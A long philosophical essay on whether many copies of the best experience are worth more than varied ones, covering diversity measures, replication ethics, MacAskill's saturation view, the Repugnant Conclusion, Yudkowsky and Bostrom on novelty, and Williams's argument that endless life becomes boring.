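Even with a perfect similarity measure, a civilization would have to decide how much quality to give up for variety. If the values of its experiences simply added up, the square-root plan would be worth 2,125, or 71% of the 3,000 available. A gentler rule, under which *n* copies were worth *n* to the power 0.9, would sacrifice less quality because C would take about 90% of the budget. Lin and Bilmes control the trade-off with a number that multiplies the reward for variety, but we can't use a number that produces good summaries to decide how much happiness a varied world is worth.

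Adding a bonus for diversity can also produce token variety. Suppose a civilization gets its additive value plus 100 points for each type of experience that exists. Its best plan has one A, one B and 990 Cs. Raising the bonus to a million points per type would not change the plan, because the civilization already has every type. Nehring and Puppe sketch a measure that would detect the problem. They imagine someone with a limited capacity to take things in, such as a tourist on an ecotrip, who encounters a random sample of what exists. A visitor who sampled ten experiences would expect to find about 1.02 types under the token plan and 2.8 under the square-root plan. Someone still has to choose the sample size instead of *q*, but the sample size at least has a clear meaning.

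None of these diversity measures depends on whether the varied things are good. A thousand different torments can be as diverse as a thousand different pleasures. Since attribute weights cannot be negative, a new kind of agony can never lower a world's diversity and will usually raise it. If each new type of experience earned a bonus of 100 points, a maximizer would create a new kind of agony worth −10 to get the bonus. Restricting the bonus to good experiences would prevent this.

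The square-root rule avoids that mistake, because it gives even the first copy of an agony negative value. But it would make a hundred people's identical agonies only ten times as bad as one person's, which is hard to accept. One could apply diminishing returns only to good experiences and add up the bad ones in full, but that asymmetry would need its own moral defence.

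## Whether many copies of the best life are worth more than one

Diminishing returns on identical lives would stop a maximizer from filling the future with copies, but people need a reason to accept that the returns diminish. It isn't obvious why a happy life should add less to the world because an identical one exists somewhere else. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, approaches the question through a choice he thinks programmers and policymakers might one day face.

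Kent imagines that Alice, Bob and other 21-year-olds are dying of a disease that has spared their brains. There is just time to scan the brains and continue these lives as conscious computer programs. The programmers can run one life of Alice's N times or run N different people's lives once each, and in either case the runs can happen all at once or one after another. All the lives would be equally good. The programs have no effect on the outside world, and Alice never knows about her other runs, which unfold identically because they all use the same random numbers. Anyone who worries that Alice would be lonely can imagine that each program contains a whole community. Copying a program is probably cheaper than scanning another brain, so if N Alices were as good as N different people, the programmers should choose the Alices.

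Kent sees no reason to prefer simultaneous runs to successive ones, provided all are certain to finish. If he is right, it makes no difference whether the replaying civilization enjoys its best moment in a billion minds at once or a billion times in a row. He gives three possible answers to how much the repeats are worth. If each life has value V and values add up, N runs of Alice are worth N × V, the same as N different lives. On the view he calls replication inferiority, they are worth less than that. On the stronger view, replication futility, they are worth no more than a single run.

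The case for futility is that once the universe contains Alice's life, running it again adds nothing, even though she appreciates it just as much each time. For inferiority, Kent finds that the usual argument for diminishing returns doesn't quite apply. People value an eleventh orange less than the first because they have tired of oranges, but nobody outside meets the Alices, and Alice can't tire of a life she doesn't remember. He still finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He might be glad of an extra year of life as an emulation, but hearing that the same year would also run elsewhere would add little to his gratitude.

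He also suggests it may be unjust to give Alice N lives and everyone else none. This argument has little to do with variety, because it would favour N people with identical lives over N runs of Alice's life, and it gives no reason to object if everybody gets the same best moment.

Near-copies of a life should have almost the same value as exact copies. Kent imagines glitches that briefly change the shade of one pixel in Alice's visual field. These hardly affect what her life is worth, so a thousand runs with different glitches should be worth almost exactly as much as a thousand perfect ones. If exact copies add no value, copies with such slight differences should add almost none.

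### One experience or two

Some people might accept replication futility because they think the second run isn't a separate life. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and he defends Duplication.

His main argument is that if Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would create no more agony, and torturing someone would cause no additional pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so nobody could add pain or pleasure to the world.

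Another argument against Unification concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers mistakenly get a reading of 3.1, but far more get the right one, which is why a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. If identical experiences merged into one, the correct readings would no longer outnumber the mistaken ones. Bostrom also points out that Unification would have strange consequences for an ordinary person. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that existed nowhere else, and stop at 10:34.

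Kent argues that experiences are hard to count because we could describe one computer as two by imagining each of its wires divided lengthwise. Bostrom answers that a second stream of experience begins only when someone inserts real insulation between the halves, because they could then respond independently to different inputs.

Bostrom's arguments make Unification hard to accept, but they don't show that a duplicate experience is as valuable as the first. Someone could agree that two blissful brains have two experiences and still think the second adds less to the world. The argument from pain is harder to dismiss, because most people don't think a second agony matters less than the first.

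### Variety as part of a world's value

The idea that multiplying the best thing might be a mistake long predates computers. In the *Theodicy* (1710), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote that a library of a thousand well-bound Virgils would be a kind of poverty. He thought God had chosen the world that combined the greatest possible variety with the greatest possible order, which rules out random static. In the nineteenth century, Franz Brentano held that variation is itself good, so two different goods can be worth more together than two similar ones. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore described "organic unities", wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. He held that a part keeps its own intrinsic value whatever whole it belongs to. On this view, a thousand identical joys could each be as good as one alone, yet the world containing them could be worth less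 than a thousand times one joy.

In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) extends this reasoning from single lives to populations. He argues that a 25-year-old should prefer dying at 75 to a coin toss between living to 125 and dying immediately, although both options offer 50 more years on average. A second 50 years might be just as pleasant as the first but matter less to the life as a whole. He proposes that things count for less when they are less distinct from one another. This would explain why it doesn't seem very important whether history repeats itself forever, as Nietzsche imagined.

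Chappell also asks you to imagine being a digital person about to split into 100 futures, 95 of them identical and the other five each different. Would you rather improve the one program that runs 95 times or the five that run once each? Anyone who chooses the five must think diversity is very important. Chappell is unsure of his own intuitions about such cases, and he leaves open whether the proportion of each kind also matters.

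Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, defends "heteric welfarism", from the Greek for "different", which ranks the diversity of experience alongside the amount of well-being and its fair distribution. In his main example, a civilization can send out many colony ships with genetically identical founders or fewer ships with different ones. Each ship will support about a million people. Livermore stipulates that the identical ships would produce more well-being in total, even allowing for the risk that one problem destroys them all, and that the colonists don't mind having near-copies. Anyone who still prefers the varied ships presumably values diversity for its own sake.

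Unlike Chappell, Livermore doesn't discount a copy's well-being, but holds that the copy adds no diversity. A large enough fleet of identical ships could therefore still be the better future, unless diversity has enough weight or the view requires some minimum amount of it. Livermore mentions both possibilities and doesn't choose between them.

### How the saturation view works

William MacAskill, who co-wrote *No Easy Eutopia*, has proposed a more exact theory with Christian Tarsney. MacAskill's Forethought draft, *The Saturation View* (2026), represents all possible kinds of experience as points on a dark colour wheel, each with its own light. Each good experience sends current to the light at its own point and to nearby lights. As a light receives more current, its brightness increases by smaller and smaller amounts and never reaches a fixed maximum. The value of a world is the total brightness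 from its good experiences minus the corresponding total for its bad ones.

In symbols, the current at point *s* from good experiences is

I⁺(s) = Σ f(uᵢ) σ(tᵢ, s)

and the value of the world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

Here uᵢ is how good experience *i* is, tᵢ is its kind, and *f* turns goodness into current. The function σ is 1 at the experience's own point and falls to 0 at some distance from it, which can be greater for better experiences. The function φ turns current into brightness, rising ever more slowly from 0 towards 1. C(s) is the most value available at a point, μ measures the size of regions, and I⁻ is the current from bad experiences.

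A toy version uses a grid of nine squares, each with a maximum value of 1. Strong experiences occupy the eight outer squares, and barely good or bad ones occupy the centre. A current of *x* gives a square a brightness of x/(x + 1). A strong experience in the middle of one side spreads its current equally over six squares. If its goodness is 6, each of those squares gets a current of 1 and a brightness of ½, so the experience is worth 3. A second copy raises the total to 4, adding 1. An equally good experience on the opposite side would add 2, and one there with a goodness of only 2.1 would add about as much as the copy. The total for copies stays below 6 however many there are, whereas a varied world can approach 9.

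In the toy model, copies lose value much faster than MacAskill intends. In his preferred version, the first copies count almost in full, and it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of them to get halfway to the limit. The toy model also allows a single kind of experience to achieve two-thirds of the maximum value. MacAskill thinks the real share would be tiny, because it seems to him that a nearly perfect world would need trillions of trillions of different kinds of experience. The replaying civilization would then miss almost all the value available. This conclusion depends on the size of the wheel and how far each light spreads, which MacAskill treats mainly as ways to make the theory fit our moral judgments, so it can do little to persuade someone who has no objection to the replay.

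To motivate the view, MacAskill describes a wonderful moment, better than anything in human history, that nobody ever experiences because a slightly better one gets all the resources. He finds this a tremendous loss. He also thinks most people would choose a varied life over endless repetition of their best moment, even if boredom were impossible. One commenter on his follow-up post, *The Saturation View: some responses*, was unmoved and suspected that the sense of loss comes from the usefulness of new experiences. The commenter said they would choose the better moment if they had no memory of having had either before. MacAskill accepts that people who don't share his starting intuition probably won't find the theory persuasive.

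The views give different results for a second blissful copy, for a life with many distant lookalikes, and for repeated suffering.

| View | A second blissful copy adds | Do distant lookalikes reduce what a good life adds? | Repeated suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive value | As much as the first | No | Counts in full |
| Replication futility | Nothing | Yes, to almost nothing if they are close enough | Adds nothing, if the view covers suffering |
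| Unification | Nothing, since it isn't a second experience | No, only exact copies do | Adds nothing if the repeat is exact |
| Chappell's diversity principle | Less than the first | Yes | Counts for less |
| Heteric welfarism | Its full well-being but no diversity | Only by making it less distinctive | Counts in full |
| Saturation view | Almost as much at first, eventually almost nothing | Yes, if there are enough of them | Eventually adds almost nothing, if treated like joy |

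### Strangers in sealed rooms

*The Reified Referent*, a forum post that criticizes the saturation view, describes two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one person has a foot massage and the other eats a wonderful meal. In the other world, both eat the meal. All the experiences are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer either world. According to the post, anyone who calls the world with two different experiences better is imagining a spectator who sees into both rooms and would enjoy the contrast.

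The post builds on a comment by Elliott Thornley, who objected that nobody benefits from the added variety. In *The Saturation View: some responses*, MacAskill replied that his claim was about the pattern of value in the world, and compared it to valuing art or nature for its own sake. *The Reified Referent* rejects this answer but concedes that other patterns raise the same puzzle. Nobody experiences the total happiness of a world. And if two people live in separate sealed rooms, one with a well-being of 2 and the other with 10, nobody experiences the inequality either, yet many people would prefer a world where both had 6. The post answers that adding up well-being at least counts only things that somebody feels. This may be a good reason to treat totals differently, but it also seems to rule out caring about equality for its own sake.

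A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that, on the saturation view, a person's well-being is no longer good for that person's sake. Moore's distinction partly answers this, since the joy can be worth just as much to the person who feels it while adding less value to the world. But this won't comfort someone who gets less help as a result. Livermore imagines a medicine that can save either a small group with a rare culture or an equal number of people from a large, uniform one. Valuing diversity gives a reason to save the small group. He suggests that equal respect might outweigh this reason when lives are at stake, though perhaps not when a society allocates fertility treatment.

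MacAskill applies his theory to experiences instead of whole lives to try to avoid automatically favouring people with unusual lives. Kent thinks any sensible measure of similarity will probably treat all existing people as too different for the problem to arise, but he worries that other measures could be misused politically as a coded way to dehumanize disliked groups.

If each experience affects only a small part of the wheel, ancient Egyptians and aliens will usually make no difference to the value of a future human life. MacAskill adds that if trillions of exact replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to create something new instead. An infinite universe is harder to deal with because it could already contain infinitely many experiences of every kind. The wheel would then be fully lit, and no good act could improve the world. This is close to Bostrom's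 objection to Unification. MacAskill would rather let additional joys make infinitely small improvements, enough to break a tie between two worlds. That still seems a strangely small difference for saving someone's life to make.

### Repeated suffering

Chappell applies his diversity principle to pain as well as pleasure. He says that if most hens in factory farms have nearly identical experiences, their suffering is less bad in total than it first appears, and he finds this result somewhat disconcerting. He answers the objection that torturing a billion people must be worse than torturing one by saying that we naturally imagine people with different memories and thoughts. He finds the intuition less clear for a billion identical brains in vats. It may be less clear, but that uncertainty is hardly a reason to discount their pain.

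Livermore holds that diversity among good experiences makes a world better, but that every instance of suffering counts in full, however common it is. Otherwise, adding copies of existing sufferers to a population might not make it worse. Critics of a similar view about single lives have called this kind of asymmetry ad hoc. Livermore answers that well-being and suffering are very different, and that nobody has explained why symmetry should be the default.

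For MacAskill the choice is more difficult, because the saturation view limits how much good a world can contain. If suffering adds up, there is no matching limit on how bad a world can be. The Forethought draft compares a billion galaxies of suffering for certain with a gamble that guarantees a far larger amount of bliss but carries a minuscule chance of creating lives slightly worse than nothing. If the number of those lives is large enough, these assumptions imply that the gamble is worse.

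If suffering saturates in the same way as joy, the view faces a different problem, which MacAskill calls "cheap suffering". In a world that already contains enough agony of one kind, it could be right to add a vast amount more of it to create one barely good life. MacAskill points out that any theory with a limit on badness has similar results when people maximize expected value under uncertainty. He regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. His follow-up post suggests treating all suffering as a single kind, so that varied tortures would be no worse than uniform ones. But if the badness of that single kind has a limit, additional suffering could still make the world almost no worse.

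The replay case contains no suffering, so someone judging it could apply the saturation view to joy and still add up pain in the ordinary way. They might defend this asymmetry by saying that a good world should contain many kinds of good thing, whereas each person in pain has a complaint that doesn't depend on anyone else. A defender of additive value could ask why each person's joy doesn't matter in the same way.

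### The price of giving up addition

Suppose three different people have lives worth 10, 9 and 9. Raising the two lower lives to 10 would help two people and harm nobody, so it seems to make the world better. Three copies of the best life would also be worth 10 each in well-being. If only levels of well-being matter, the copies must be better than the original three lives. MacAskill rejects this last step because he thinks two worlds with equal well-being can differ in value if they contain different kinds of experience. He also has to accept that a change can benefit everyone and still make the world worse if it reduces variety enough.

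If value is not additive, we can also no longer always compare two futures while ignoring everyone they leave unaffected. Tarsney and Thomas argue, however, that this background population may be so large that some arguments from the enormous size of the future succeed whether or not value is additive.

Additive value is also simpler. Chappell acknowledges the worry that his approach has so many adjustable details that it amounts to curve-fitting, but he thinks moral theories should fit our judgments about cases. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a more basic objection to MacAskill's wheel. It argues that variety creates value as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about, so nobody could draw a map of experiences in advance and score it.

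### The Repugnant Conclusion

An advantage of these views is that they may avoid what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If value is additive, then for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Kent notes that if those lives are all drab in similar ways, replication inferiority or futility could block the conclusion. *Eigenism* (2026) argues similarly that even an unlimited number of barely happy, largely redundant newcomers can add only a limited amount of value.

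But the lives might not be alike. Parfit pictured people with nothing but muzak and potatoes, and Chappell suggests that the sameness of their lives is part of what repels us. When he instead imagines a world of modest lives that each make a distinctive contribution, he finds it less repugnant to prefer that world to a smaller, happier one. Livermore agrees that the usual picture mixes up low quality with uniformity. His own view can still favour a huge population of barely worthwhile lives if they are varied enough.

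MacAskill wants to avoid the conclusion, so he assumes that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the wheel. In the toy version, they light only the central square and can never be worth more than 1 in total, while endless copies of a single excellent experience can approach 6. He defends the assumption partly on the grounds that it gives the right answer, which is not an independent argument for it. He also argues that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, can't be barely good, so barely good experiences are less varied. A commenter on the follow-up post replied that there may be far more distinct experiences than anyone will ever have, enough for 10²⁰ different, barely worthwhile lives to outweigh ten million excellent ones.

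Even if MacAskill is right about experiences, the argument doesn't apply to whole lives. A life full of intense joys and equally intense miseries could be barely worth living and still be extremely varied. Because he applies the theory to experiences, MacAskill accepts that enough of these "rollercoaster" lives could be better than a population of excellent ones. He doesn't find this version of the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant, and he is commissioning research on whether other people do.

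## Whether a very long-lived mind would run out of new things

MacAskill thinks a nearly perfect world would need trillions of trillions of different kinds of experience, but nobody knows whether that many exist. The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us*, a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, mentions that the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill had a similar worry about music. He was seriously depressed by the thought that a humanity with no problems left might not have enough of it to keep everyone happy all day. The reviewer replies that there is now more material than there are people to cope with it.

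A very long-lived mind would not soon run out of different things. A life of a billion years with one new item every minute needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ items. A seven-by-seven grid of squares, each black or white, has 2⁴⁹ possible patterns, which is enough for the whole life with 70 million years to spare. At the same rate, the patterns of an eight-by-eight grid would last 35 trillion years.

But nearly all of these patterns look like static. If the similarity of two grids is the share of squares on which they match, any grid has an average similarity of 0.5 to a random one. On the Leinster–Cobbold measure, all 563 trillion seven-by-seven patterns are then only as diverse as two completely dissimilar items. That is probably too low, but a billion years of static would hardly be a full life. The dispute is about how many distinct kinds of thing are worth having. Thirty yes-or-no features would give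 a new kind every year for a billion years if every combination made a real difference.

### Insights that use themselves up

Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008), written a month before *In Praise of Boredom*, starts with a character from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a mind running on a computer, has composed over three hundred comic operas, proved new results in group theory and studied the brain for 67 years. Now he has carved 162,329 table legs, having altered himself to find the work fascinating. Yudkowsky objects that the last leg taught Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the others, and asks whether anyone who lived long enough would be reduced to this. (One commenter read the novel differently. In his view, Peer's software had picked table legs at random, and Peer hadn't run out of harder things to do.)

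Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone solving a cube for the first time can discover general ideas, such as that some positions are impossible to reach, or that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone. A second scrambled cube may still be hard, but these ideas are no longer new. Solving a larger cube, or even a four-dimensional one, probably won't reveal anything as fundamental. An insight is deep because it makes many later problems easier, so the deepest insights also remove the most novelty from those problems.

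Yudkowsky disputes the idea that clever minds would run out of new things sooner. He argues that a chimpanzee can't get bored with the ideas in a Rubik's Cube because it can't understand them. The problems that suit a mind are neither trivial nor impossible for it. As the mind learns, some problems become too easy, but others come within reach. For example, group theory is easier to invent after solving the cube. A mind that also grew more intelligent would have to leave each level of intelligence after exploring only a tiny fraction of the problems available there.

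He supports this by comparing growth rates. The number of problems that a mind of size N can represent grows roughly as 2ᴺ. Even if the number of enjoyable ones grew only as N², he argues, there would be far more than anyone could use. But we can't work out how many there are from a growth rate alone. A larger mind may also learn faster, and growth postpones the end only if the supply of insights grows faster than the speed of learning. Suppose a mind of size 10 has 100 insights within reach, learns 10 a year, and finishes in ten years. A mind of size 20 has 400 within reach, which would take it twenty years at 20 a year but only ten at 40 a year.

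For growth to keep a mind from running out of new things, it also has to bring new kinds of insight within reach. Yudkowsky believes that some insights require a brain of a certain size and design, and that there is no largest useful size, though he leaves the argument for another time. He thinks Egan believes that humans can understand anything that can be understood. If that is right, a larger mind would only reach the same insights sooner.

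Yudkowsky considers the possibility that deep insights run out, then shallow ones, until the only new things left to learn are facts such as 845 times 109 being 92,105. His best evidence against this comes from the Busy Beaver problem. The problem concerns Turing machines, which are very simple models of computers with a fixed table of rules and a limited number of internal states. It asks for the most steps a machine with N states can take if it eventually stops. In 2008, mathematicians had proved only the first four answers, which are 1, 6, 21 and 107. They believed the fifth was 47,176,870 and knew the sixth had at least 2,880 digits.

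No single program can compute the Busy Beaver number for every N. If one could, we could use it to tell whether any given machine ever stops, since a machine that runs for longer than the Busy Beaver number for its size never stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every machine. Larger machines must therefore keep doing things that no fixed set of rules can predict. Yudkowsky thinks this suggests an endless series of insights that don't reduce to earlier ones, but he calls the argument inconclusive.

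The result shows that there will always be more to find out, but not that the new facts are deep, since an endless series of coin tosses can't be reduced to a rule either. One commenter asked what use it would be to solve the problem for 254 states, and was more horrified by an eternity of pointless theorems than by endless pleasure. Another doubted that the universe contains enough natural problems for everyone, and saw no difference between the *n*th irrelevant piece of mathematics and the *n*th table leg.

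### Why a mind of fixed size repeats itself

To keep having new insights forever, a mind would also need unlimited room for them. If *n* bits are enough to describe a mind's whole state, including its memories, it has at most 2ⁿ possible states. A three-bit mind has at most eight, so by its ninth moment it must have been in the same state twice. If nothing outside affects the mind and each state determines the next, it will then repeat the same sequence of states forever. Chance or new input can break the loop, but the mind will still keep returning to old states.

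A mind that returned to an earlier state couldn't notice the repetition, because its memories are part of its state and would be exactly what they were before. It also couldn't keep count of its age forever, because the years would eventually outnumber the states it has to record them.

For a life of a billion years, this limit hardly matters. A mind that changed state a trillion times a second would pass through about 3 × 10²⁸ states, few enough to label with 95 binary digits. But a 95-digit binary counter that only added one at each step would also go a billion years without repeating a state, so avoiding repetition isn't enough to make a long life desirable.

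A mind that kept growing could avoid repetition altogether, even if it grew very slowly, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible states. Remembering everything takes much more storage than avoiding repetition. A record of one 49-bit item per minute for a billion years would fill 3.2 million gigabytes, and it would keep growing as the mind aged. Yudkowsky wonders whether even the lessons of human history, with duplicates removed, would fit into one human brain without the mind disintegrating under unrelated associations.

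Growth may have a limit too. If humanity can affect only about 20 billion galaxies, as Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate, and each galaxy can store only a finite amount of information, no mind can grow forever. A mind that lasted forever would therefore eventually repeat itself, though one that lasted for a long but finite time might not.

### Bostrom on interest

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which machines do all useful work and people can redesign their own nature. In a scholarly review of the same title, Hammerton (2024) points out that the book tries out ideas and hedges on several key questions instead of defending one thesis. The book's remarks on whether the solved world would stay interesting support several different answers.

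Bostrom expects diminishing returns to set in "quite quickly" within a single life, in a passage quoted in a review at steve.blog (2024). If the interest of each year were its share of the life so far, year *n* would be worth 1/*n*. An 80-year life would then add up to about 5, and a billion-year life to about 21, so living 12.5 million times longer would give only about four times as much interest. If year *n* were worth 1/*n*² instead, the total could never exceed 1.65, and the first ten years would contain 94% of it.

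These formulas measure each year against the years before it, but Bostrom recognizes that there are other ways to measure. In a passage from the *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, he concedes that his lectures will probably interest his audience less than the toy xylophone they received when they turned one. But he suggests that the greater sophistication of adults' thoughts may make up for their slower progress. If we measure by absolute sophistication, a mind that kept growing might find its later years the most interesting.

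Bostrom predicts that objective interestingness for civilization as a whole will probably peak around the development of machine superintelligence. It might stay very high for a decade or so, then sink far below the level of even relatively stagnant periods of history, because the most important discoveries may already have been made. The steve.blog reviewer calls this "patently false". He argues that every idea recombines earlier ones, so the possibilities grow exponentially and we will never finish exploring them. He adds that predicting what processes such as evolution and culture will produce requires simulating something about as complex.

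The reviewer describes this growth in terms of pairs of ideas, but the number of pairs doesn't grow exponentially. A thousand ideas form only 499,500 pairs. Counting groups of all sizes does give exponential growth, with about 10³⁰¹ groups for a thousand ideas. Either way, he and Bostrom could both be right, because ideas might never run out even if the most important ones come early, just as the terms 1/*n*² go on forever but have a finite sum. To decide between them, we would need to know how quickly the importance of new ideas falls, which we can't work out from the number of combinations.

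A peak in discovery also wouldn't stop individuals from learning things that were new to them. In an essay collected on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that people should stop worrying about what others know. Somebody in a large enough universe already knows the answer to any answerable question, and he thinks it would be silly if this spoiled the joy of discovery for everyone else. His argument works less well in Bostrom's solved world, where, as Hammerton explains, machines could edit knowledge directly into people's brains, which would make study pointless. People could still study for pleasure, though a commenter on *Complex Novelty* complained that this would mean pretending the faster way didn't exist.

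The *New Book Summary* of *Deep Utopia* on the site ToSummarise says Bostrom answers that interestingness depends on scale. One person can contribute almost nothing new on the largest scale, but this needn't matter on smaller ones. *Book Review*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, says that Bostrom's many pages on the subject convinced the reviewer of his own confusion about what kind of interestingness he valued.

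Some good things don't depend on new discoveries. The 162,330th cup of tea doesn't have to teach the drinker anything. The number is presumably a joke about Peer's table legs, which total one fewer. Bostrom also distinguishes timeless truths from changing patterns. A physicist could run out of fundamental laws, whereas someone who records or paints a changing world has better prospects of "never running out of material". He admits that other minds would do this work far more efficiently.

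He compares a life to a kaleidoscope to argue that even a mind that had stopped growing could have "inexhaustible richness and novelty" on some levels. Taken literally, this can't be right for a mind of fixed size that lives forever, because it could tell only a finite number of patterns apart, even if the kaleidoscope had infinitely many. *The voyage of novelty*, an essay about artificial minds, calls novelty that fits in with what a mind already has "endosystemic". The kaleidoscope seems to offer only this kind, since its rules never change.

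### Are finer distinctions a cheat?

Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art. If they did, he suggests, they could slightly change what they find interesting and learn to appreciate ever finer gradations, which would give them an enormous number of new items. With four shades instead of two, the seven-by-seven grid would have about 3 × 10²⁹ patterns, enough for 6 × 10²³ years. A supply this easy to increase looks suspicious, and it recalls Yudkowsky's aliens, who are content with a new shade of pixel.

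Noticing a difference is distinct from deciding to care about it. A musician who learns to hear that two recordings use different tunings can use that knowledge to understand other performances, so the discovery counts as novelty by Yudkowsky's learning test. A listener who adjusts his brain so that the same two recordings thrill him as if he had never heard them has learned nothing. If people may change their standards whenever they run out of new things, they could also choose standards by which one experience stays interesting forever, and then the replaying civilization would have no shortage of novelty either.

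According to the *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom replies that the art doesn't have to be interesting in itself, because its purpose is to give people something better to do than stimulate their brains directly. This may satisfy someone whose only objection is to direct stimulation, but it leaves open whether there would still be something new to find.

### Forgetting

The same *Book Review* considers a more drastic way to restore novelty. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where people could give up utopia's protections and climb Everest at a real risk of death. The reviewer wonders whether people there could also have knowledge erased. Those who regretted learning whether God exists could forget the answer and have their intelligence reduced so they couldn't work it out again. Someone tired of perfection could spend a century as Napoleon, born in Corsica in 1769 with little or no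 memory of any earlier life.

Forgetting would make a small supply of experiences last much longer. If a mind forgot everything at the end of each century, a hundred years of material would be enough for a billion-year life made up of ten million very similar centuries. Each would feel new, as the same pleasant day does to a man with no lasting memory, but a repeated century isn't novel if the same mind lives through it. If the erasure is so thorough that a different mind lives through the next century, it is new to that mind, but the original mind has gained nothing and may have ceased to exist.

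Milder forgetting is more attractive. People enjoy rereading a detective story once they have forgotten who did it, and they remain themselves. Insights are harder to forget than endings because other knowledge depends on them. Someone who wanted to rediscover the ideas in a Rubik's Cube would also have to forget any mathematics they had built on those ideas, and forgetting a deeper insight would mean losing more of who they are.

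A mind unwilling to accept this drawback could still repeat its experiences. Suppose it had a trillion years of worthwhile experiences, then relived them repeatedly in the same order. After the first cycle, it would have no more novelty than the replaying civilization has after its first moment, but its life would contain vastly more variety. Some minds might want to repeat the cycle, while others might not.

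## The argument that endless life must become boring

A mind could have plenty of new things left to do and still lose interest in all of them. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought this would happen to any human who lived long enough. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek. As Tsuruta recounts in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, the emperor Rudolf II asks his physician for an elixir of life, worries that it might be poison, and orders him to try it on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. The elixir gives her another 300 years, which she spends in several countries under names with the same initials. By the time of the play she is Emilia Marty, a famous opera singer.

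Williams gives her age as 342, though other readers of the play have put it at 337 or 347. Audiences adore her, but she says that singing is the same as silence and that she has felt bored and empty for two hundred years. She could take the elixir again, but she refuses it and dies.

Williams thought she was bored because "everything that could happen and make sense to one particular human being of 42", her apparent age, had already happened to her. He argued that anyone who lived forever would end up the same way, whatever their luck or personality. He concluded that it is good that people are mortal, even though death is usually an evil when it comes.

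### What keeps a person going

Williams explained both parts of this view by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Many desires depend on the assumption of being alive. Wanting to eat when hungry, for example, doesn't in itself give a person a reason to stay alive. But a person who considers suicide and decides against it must have a desire that doesn't depend on this assumption, because she is deciding whether to live. Williams called this a categorical desire. Wanting to raise a child or finish a book can be one. Most people have a network of such desires and can lose one without losing their reason to live.

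Williams set two conditions for wanting to live forever. The person who lives forever must be me, and that person's life must offer some hope for what I care about now. John Martin Fischer, one of his main critics, named these the identity condition and the attractiveness condition. Together they produce a dilemma. If my character stays the same, I will eventually exhaust everything a person like me could care about. If it changes enough to give me new interests, the later person may not be me, or may live a life I have no reason to want.

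Elina is an awkward example of this. In *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, Mitchell-Yellin points out that Williams seems to tie identity to shared categorical desires. If Elina has lost all of hers, then the bored woman on stage isn't Elina. If she still has them and they no longer move her, then a categorical desire isn't enough to give someone a reason to live. Mitchell-Yellin proposes replacing desires with values. He argues that the greatest threat to an immortal is then the disappearance of the things she finds worthwhile, and that getting too much of what she wants is a smaller threat.

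Elina has outlived her partners and her twenty children. Tsuruta thinks Elina could have found new people to love, and compares Elina's situation with her own life among cats. Tsuruta has outlived a dozen of them, grieved for each one and gone on to meet others. Whether or not the comparison holds for human families, bereavement could explain Elina's coldness as well as boredom does, and we can't tell from one fictional character which is responsible. If loss is the main danger, a civilization that replays its best moment is unusually safe, because what it values never goes away.

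### Boredom as a kind of perception

Williams distinguished Elina's boredom from the ordinary tiresome kind. He called it a reaction "almost perceptual in character" to "the poverty of one's relation to the environment". People can be bored because they haven't noticed or understood enough, but he added that they can also fail to be bored because they haven't noticed or reflected enough. Removing an immortal man's awareness of "other times, other interests, and other possibilities" might keep him content at every moment.

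This directly challenges the replay case. If boredom is like a perception, the designer in *Against Against Boredom* can't remove it without harming the inhabitants. Their lives stay as poor as they were, and they can no longer tell, much as Gibson couldn't feel the stove burning him. Elina's boredom also led her to do something about her situation, whereas someone who couldn't feel it might have kept taking the elixir indefinitely.

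If boredom is like a perception, we can't conclude that nothing is wrong just because nobody is bored. But the comparison doesn't show that anything is wrong, because perceptions can be mistaken. Someone who thinks the best experience is as good the billionth time as the first will say that a bored inhabitant has misperceived a perfectly good life, and that removing her boredom corrects an error.

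Beglin emphasizes in *Immortality, Boredom, and Standing for Something* that Williams was complaining about a poor relation between a person and the world. A bored person may know that the world is full of worthwhile things and still be unable to engage with them. Suppose one drug dulls her boredom but leaves her still unable to care about anything, while another restores her ability to care. Williams's complaint applies only to the first, because the second improves her relation to the world. The replaying civilization can claim to have taken the second drug, because its members are completely absorbed in what they are doing. A critic could answer that being absorbed in one thing forever, and in nothing else, is itself a poor relation to the world. I doubt many people would call it a rich one, but this answer relies on a judgment about variety that the theory of boredom doesn't supply.

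Williams also limited his claim to people who remain conscious of themselves and have already acquired "a character, interests, tastes, and impatiences" during a finite life. A woman who left an ordinary life for the replay would have to lose awareness of things she once cared about. It is harder to say what awareness a mind built for the replay would have lost, since it would have no such history.

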